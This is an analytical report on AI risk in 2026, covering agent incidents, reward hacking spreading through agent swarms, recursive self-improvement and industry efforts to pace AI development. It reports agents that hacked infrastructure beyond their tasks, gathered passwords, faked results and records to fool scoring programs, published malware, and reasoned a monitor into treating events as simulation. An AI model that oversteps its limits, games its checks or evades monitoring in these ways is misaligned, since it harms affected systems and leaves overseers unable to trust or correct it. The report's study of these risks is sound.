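In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers want. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the company's evidence as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If METR is right, these models are safe mostly because their capabilities are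 limited, and Anthropic and its competitors are working to increase those capabilities.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, published in November, helps explain why so many of OpenAI's agents joined in. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to discourage them, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

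This could become a small runaway process. If each cheating agent had three honest neighbours and 44% of them copied it, it would produce 1.3 new cheats on average, and the cheating would spread until no honest agents were left. Real networks are messier, and an agent may have several cheating neighbours at once. But tests of single agents, still the usual kind, could seriously underestimate how badly a large group will behave. Vaid's experiments measured cheating, though, and an agent that copies a cheat may still refuse to attack a company.

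### Early loss of control, or poor security?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks reward hacking could lead directly to catastrophe. In November he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. A model that learns to do this might eventually take control of whatever decides its score.

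Evan Hubinger, who studies alignment at Anthropic, argued in a November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that current models are fairly well aligned but that the hardest part is still to come. He worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, which could favour systems that gather power because power helps with almost any task. In a mild example of this from OpenAI's records, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

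In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He still thought the danger was real, because training is unpredictable and produces many strange behaviours, some of which could be persistent and destructive.

Researchers' estimates of the danger differ widely. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave human extinction within 30 years a 10% to 20% chance in 2024. Yampolskiy's figure is close to 100%, while LeCun has called the risk smaller than that of an asteroid. These are probabilities of different events over different periods, so averaging them would not be meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor argued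 in 2024 that governments should not base policy on such numbers, because nobody has a record of similar cases or a tested theory to calculate them from. They are right that the figures are not measurements, but a government that ignores them still has to act on some estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is zero.

Many security specialists see the incidents of 2026 as ordinary failures by identifiable companies. An expert quoted by Scientific American found no wholly new hacking method in OpenAI's case, though he was struck by how the agent combined several flaws and kept going. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, said that his own agents could already do similar things without the latest models, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger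 Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) saw the Anthropic cases mainly as a lesson in managing access and test environments.

All four of Anthropic's cases involved tests from one contractor, which had left a connection open. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not stop the runs.

Other critics think talk of machines escaping distracts from what people do with them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued this in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the harm comes from the people and companies that use these systems, and that stories about powerful machines help those companies avoid responsibility. The WorkOS case gives them some support, because the agent ran on a hacking tool called ARTEX. Bot Mutiny had previously covered attacks in which people used ARTEX deliberately, including one against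 South Korean banks.

Still, poor security and misalignment can both be part of the explanation. An open connection explains how Mythos 5 could reach a public software library, but not why it published malware there after writing in its reasoning that this was "NOT okay" on the real internet. Blaming OpenAI is fair, but it doesn't show that the company was in control. OpenAI had a clear goal for its agents, and for eleven days it didn't know it was failing to achieve that goal.

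### What would tell the two readings apart

If these were mainly security failures, proper isolation, clear instructions and monitoring should make them very rare, and they should stay rare as models improve. Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke out of one of the company's own sandboxes to reach outside systems. On the other hand, the repairs that OpenAI made on 5 and 6 July kept its agents off the internet for only about two days. A hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to 700 attackers, would still leave seven, and a single agent found the passwords that let the others in.

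Another sign would be whether models stop when they have conclusive evidence that they are harming real people. Mythos 5 stopped. If more capable models carried on, better-sealed test environments would only hide the problem.

Evidence of an early loss of control would be stronger if agents tried to stay out of people's reach, for example by copying themselves elsewhere or resisting shutdown. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to avoid oversight. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records of their actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain faked results. But they were trying to fool the scoring program, and Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they seldom seemed to want to deceive people. This difference may not last, because a method for deceiving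 an automatic scorer could also deceive a person who relies on the same records. Anthropic has already found that one of its new monitoring programs would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was a simulation.

The simplest way to track control over agents is to measure how long they act before anyone responsible for them notices. The British institute took about three days, OpenAI took eleven days, and Anthropic took roughly seven months in the case from January. Security teams can shorten these delays, and all three organizations have promised live monitoring. The companies will have good grounds for saying that they are in control if the delays shrink to minutes and stay there as the agents get faster, but not if the victims keep finding out first, as Hugging Face did.

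## AI that helps build better AI

OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for eleven days in July 2026, but its staff still decided what the company would build next. People could lose control of progress itself if AI took over the work of improving AI. Each model might then help build a better one in less time than the last one took, until nobody could follow the process well enough to steer it.

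Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the phrase in different ways. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some people mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost every tool in history. Others mean a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask more specifically whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if nobody added more researchers or computers.

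### Good's argument and the sceptics of 2009

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, set out the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

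Good's premises don't support the word "unquestionably". By definition the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person, but that guarantees only the first step. For an explosion, the improvements must also keep coming without shrinking too fast or taking ever longer. If the first machine designed a successor 10% better than itself, and the next improvements were 1%, 0.1% and so on, the machines would level off about 11% above the first. Good also assumed that people can build an ultraintelligent machine and that only design ability limits progress, but even a brilliant designer needs materials, electricity and time to test its ideas.

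Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He treated the intelligence explosion and the loss of control as separate matters, and his argument covers only the explosion.

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked leading researchers to examine ideas like Good's. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen partly to recall the biologists' meeting there in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. It suggested that researchers explain to the public how unlikely these outcomes were.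 Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and more work on the different forms it might take.

The panel's interim report contains no argument against Good's premises, but it does mention that AI scientists openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing, which probably did much to reassure them. The panel had judged a claim about the long run largely by the speed of the field in 2009. About five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman told an audience that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that computers had begun to recognize what was in an image.

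### How returns to research decide the outcome

Good's argument leaves out the returns to research, which a simple model can describe. In this model, AI does all the research on improving AI, using a fixed stock of computers, and capability means the amount of research AI can do in a day. Each time the total research ever done doubles, capability doubles r times, so r measures the returns to research.

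To double capability, the research total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the last, but AI does that research twice as fast. The doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would take only about 41 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so the doublings take 12 months, 24 months, 48 months and so on. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes 12 months.

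| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

When r is 2, the formula implies endless doublings within 41 months. Nothing physical can do that, so the formula must fail at some point. It could still hold long enough to change the world, since ten doublings are a thousandfold gain.

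The model leaves out the research that people still do and the computers that companies keep buying. It treats capability as a single number, although AI is good at some research tasks and poor at others. It also ignores the time needed to train new models. Most importantly, r can change. It will fall as the easy discoveries run out, so AI progress might speed up for a few doublings and then slow down again.

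### Estimates of r

If capability and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. By one widely used estimate, efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, on the boundary.

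Other estimates of efficiency growth that they list would put r above or below 1. If research effort triples yearly, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency implies an r of 2.1, and a 2.5-fold gain implies 0.8. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The data can't support a confident claim that r is on one side of 1 or the other. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, call the data and assumptions behind this debate shakier than most people realize, and want companies to run experiments that would measure the effect directly.

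Sceptics often point out that ideas get harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet r for chips was high, at around 5, because research grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled roughly 20 times over the same period. People did the research, and their number did not double every time the number of transistors did, so chip progress did not explode.

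AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much each improvement adds to research effort. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points also doubled research effort, or added roughly 15% per point.

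Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Later models scored 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain for each point compounds to a roughly fourfold gain over 16 points. The staff probably exaggerated, so even 9% may be too high. On these figures, the feedback was a little over half as strong as it would have to be, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

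### Software, chips and robots

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run models. This loop could be the fastest, because a company can use a better method on the computers it already owns. In the second loop, AI designs better chips. Existing factories can make them, but engineers first have to test each design, and production and installation take many months. In the third, AI and robots produce more chips by building more factories and equipment. A large chip factory now takes years to build and costs more than $10 billion.

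A wider and slower loop involves all of industry. If robots could mine ore, make parts, build factories and assemble more robots, industry could grow without more human workers. If the stock of robots and factories doubled every year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years. If each generation also worked faster than the last, the doubling time would shrink. Robots today depend on thousands of human suppliers, so this loop has barely begun. It would also be the easiest loop for governments to notice and interrupt, since factories and mines need land, permits and roads, while a software loop could speed up inside a few existing buildings.

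Money links the loops, because better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside AI companies. In their model, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates by itself when the total is above 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would not be enough alone, but an economic loop of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1. An r below 1 therefore does not rule out an explosion, but it would make one slower, because part of every round would have to pass through factories and markets.

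### What could slow the loops down

Work that only people can do limits how much AI can speed up the rest. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast, and people do the remainder at their old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

An AI that did 80% of the work ten times as fast would make research about 3.6 times as fast. Even if it did that 80% instantly, research would be at most five times as fast, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one. As long as a few important tasks stay near the bottom of that scale, the speed of research will depend on how fast people can do them.

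The need for experiments is another limit. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models, and nearly all the rest for experiments. A million AIs with good research ideas would still have to wait for the same computers to test them. They might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, the only attempt to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive. Some training methods also show their full advantage only in very large models. If most of the important methods are like this, AI could invent ones that are useless until someone builds a bigger computer.

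Training a large model also takes weeks or months. In the example with r at 2, the tenth doubling would take about 16 days, so companies would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, leaving less for improving the models.

Bigger data centres also need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build, and the consent of the people who live nearby. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects. These requirements limit the loops that depend on more computers, but have much less effect on a software loop running on computers that already have power.

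Finally, AI may use up the easy discoveries. Cunningham and Manish Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares AI research to picking fruit, with AI quickly clearing the lower branches. When the programmer Andrej Karpathy let agents improve a small training program, they found real gains, but mostly by adjusting settings. Some components also have limits on how much they can improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, further research can at most double its speed on that chip.

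### How much AI research AI does now

AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at such companies code entirely through AI. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day by spring 2026 as in 2024. Research has not become eight times as fast, because people also use AI to write code for jobs they would once have skipped. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that the increase made individual researchers more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes* (2026). METR also found that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard automatic test.

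OpenAI has measured how much its agents can do alone. Between March and October 2026, they went from completing 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours to completing 46%, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved watching over a training run but only 35% of those that involved starting one. OpenAI says that humans are "still central to AI development" and that its report should not be read as an intention to pursue full self-improvement. So by its own account, no model there is improving itself without people. The company does, however, aim to have an AI system that can advance AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

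The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

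METR urged caution because its measure favours tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that publishing it would show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement, in which he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

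In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. By the formula above, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work doubles the overall speed if the other 45% does not change.

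A doubling of speed does not show that the acceleration will sustain itself, because the companies have also greatly increased their use of AI. In the six months to July, OpenAI increased the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents 100-fold. If a huge increase in AI labour brings a modest increase in speed, returns may be low, or people and experiments may be slowing the agents down. METR looked for such obstacles and found none that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

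AI did poorly when researchers gave it complete research projects. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Kirgis and colleagues set a more open task in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (July 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and $3,000 to answer each one. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but failed to abandon ideas that were not working. The agents' own automatic reviewers found many of the faults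 the human experts later named, but the agents largely failed to fix them, and neither agent spent half its budget.

Two projects are a small sample, and newer models have surpassed the ones these agents used. Still, the agents carried out research well enough but judged it badly, and judgement may be what limits how fast AI can improve itself.

AI's achievements in mathematics make it harder to believe that AI can only execute other people's ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao once described AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems", but its record now includes harder ones. An OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture in 2026, and Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI has also helped to settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 87 years.

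A computer can check a mathematical proof easily and with near certainty, so a model can try thousands of approaches and learn from each failure. Testing a new way to train AI may need an expensive experiment, and the result may be ambiguous. But some AI research is also easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress may therefore speed up in tasks with clear answers well before it does in messier ones. A breakthrough in the clearer tasks, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, could then help with the messier ones.

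This evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research considerably while people still choose its direction. Forecasts of when that will change are years apart. In February 2026, Kwa's model of AI progress predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. In May, Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that after METR's report, some analysts extended Anthropic's trend and arrived at near-full automation by the end of 2027. That trend is short and its causes are mostly secret, so 2027 deserves less weight than its precision suggests, though it is no longer far-fetched.

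### When fast progress would become uncontrolled progress

Speed alone does not determine whether people can control a technology, and the argument about gradual disempowerment shows that they can lose control of something slow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes two groups of experts who both expect AI to improve itself explosively. One group thinks that whoever reaches that point first will keep control of the resulting systems and could use them to dominate everyone else. The other thinks that nobody will keep control.

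Acceleration would remove human direction only if models improved faster than people could check them. Suppose a company needs three months to test each new model, and r is 2. The fifth doubling also takes three months. The sixth takes about two, so from then on each model is finished before anyone has finished testing the previous one. This would happen less than three years after the start. Rodriguez also argues, without the numbers, that each round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps to build the next.

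AI could also speed up testing, but the tests are already becoming less reliable. METR's notes describe a November study of 55 tests in which recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the situation looked fake. Cheating also makes abilities hard to measure. In June METR tried to measure the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a result of 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, though it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Without reliable measurements, it will be hard to tell how fast AI's abilities are growing.

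For AI progress to escape human control, people would also have to stop approving each step or lose the power to refuse. At present, every large training run needs a budget, a data centre and someone's decision to start it. While that remains true, AI progress resembles Drexler and Phoenix's factory in a box, which can keep doubling its output only if its owner orders and supplies each round. A company might give up this power voluntarily. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive lead, so companies have strong incentives to take people out of the process. Approval can also become a formality. A manager who approves every run because the AI recommends it, and who could not explain the recommendation, has given up control.

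Even then, people might get what they wanted if every model built a successor that shared its makers' goals. The third condition is therefore that goals drift, or were wrong from the start, and nobody corrects them. Small errors could add up. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on the intended goals, the chance that they survived would be about 90% after ten generations and 61% after fifty. The 99% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that no later model or person repairs an error. A later model might be better than people at finding errors, but it would have a reason to hide them if its own goals were wrong.

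Even if the models stayed faithful, it would matter whom they were faithful to. A company whose AI obeyed it perfectly might still be in control while governments, competitors and the public had no say in the course of technology. Koçak and colleagues report that LeCun doubts any company could keep such a lead, because he expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry. AI breakthroughs have usually spread quickly so far, but this is less certain when a lead of a few months is worth several doublings, or when companies keep their discoveries to themselves.

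Outsiders already lack some of the information they need to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for stricter security and monitoring is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which had access to private data, found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". People at Anthropic could still have slowed the work down, but outsiders who wanted to slow it would have had to rely on figures that were too low.

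## The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Their own companies were setting the pace, so the year is an unusually direct test of whether people can control how fast a technology advances.

### From a petition to a delayed training run

In June, Anthropic asked for the option of a global pause that outsiders could verify, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports. The company pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge because at least one rival would always refuse.

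On 9 July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its plan, the United States and China would jointly pause the most advanced research for a couple of years. Semafor's *View* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

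Later that month 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* prints in full. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (the most capable models). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this helped attract so many signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. Clark notes that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves also endorsed the letter.

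Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Coxon's resignation and a post he wrote with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had long argued that companies could keep building more capable models if they also invested in safety and competed to be the safest. Now he wrote that they also had to slow improvements in capability. He said that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within 6 to 12 months, more powerful agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars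 of damage. Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment research would greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators.

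Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support. But Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

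News came on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned.

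On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

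### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) attributes this mainly to Anthropic postponing one training run without stopping its research. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale work continues. Staff and AI agents can keep testing ideas with the best model they already have, and the January run can use whatever they discover.

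A simplified calculation, much cruder than the project's own model, shows what the estimate depends on. Suppose that the postponed model would make research g times as fast as the current best model does. During the delay the company works at the old speed, so

time lost = length of delay × (1 − 1/g).

If a 42-day delay loses the company two to three days, the new model would speed up research by only about 5% to 8% (a g of 1.05 to 1.08). The company would lose 21 days if the model doubled the speed of research, and all 42 if research stopped completely during the delay.

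The estimate therefore assumes that other research can make up for most of the gains from a new round of pretraining. If a dangerous ability required more pretraining, the delay would be close to six weeks. Lifland thinks the project's figure is slightly too low. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule, Anthropic may guard them better, which was Amodei's stated purpose.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model. It found that researchers would lose little from each wait, because the model they already had would be only slightly worse than the new one. But the wait applies to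 every new model, so the losses add up.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

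None of these measures comes close to the delay of a year or two that Amodei hoped for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power for research on capabilities. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A cap slows research more than a wait does because researchers need computing power for every experiment, whichever AI model helps them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that used 64% of its computing power for such research would shift most of that computing power to serving customers and to safety work.

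All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and Lifland says the uncertainty is wide. They are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

### The problem of slowing down first

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* explains that while a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

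Suppose two rival developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. In this table of invented numbers, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B would both rather slow down together, which is worth 3 to each, than race, which is worth 1 to each. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. If A believes that B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to A, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A does better by slowing down only if p is more than one half. Two developers can both sincerely want a slowdown and still race because neither trusts the other enough.

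If racing against a slower rival were worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market, trust would not be enough. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the other company did. A government could make slowing the better choice in every case by penalizing racing by more than 1 point. Amodei seems to think companies need something of this kind, since he wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

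Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own, which the table does not predict. The simplest explanation is that the delay did the company little harm. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares that day, but investors clearly did not panic. Caution can also attract recruits. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in a practice once a few recruits had told them it was why they joined Anthropic.

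Even companies that trust each other may face legal trouble if they agree to slow down, because competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law allows.

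### What verification changes

A company that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to fear that it will be the only one to slow down. METR, an outside group, studied Anthropic using the company's internal data and found that its pace had roughly doubled. Without that access, rivals and governments would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from the public version. But METR admits in its report that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. A rival deciding whether to slow down would also have to rely on it. METR's judgement might be enough, since nuclear inspectors also keep much of what they learn confidential, but this means relying heavily on one small organization.

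METR also could not force Anthropic to act on its findings. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for stricter precautions.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organizations, each of which works within an agreed scope. Mowshowitz welcomes these arrangements but thinks they fall short of what the companies promised, because the companies still want to protect their intellectual property.

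Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay. They never saw the original start date, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, and its new products came out on time. The post accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An evaluator inside the company could confirm a start date, but the 14-day wait would be much harder to check because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts as safety.

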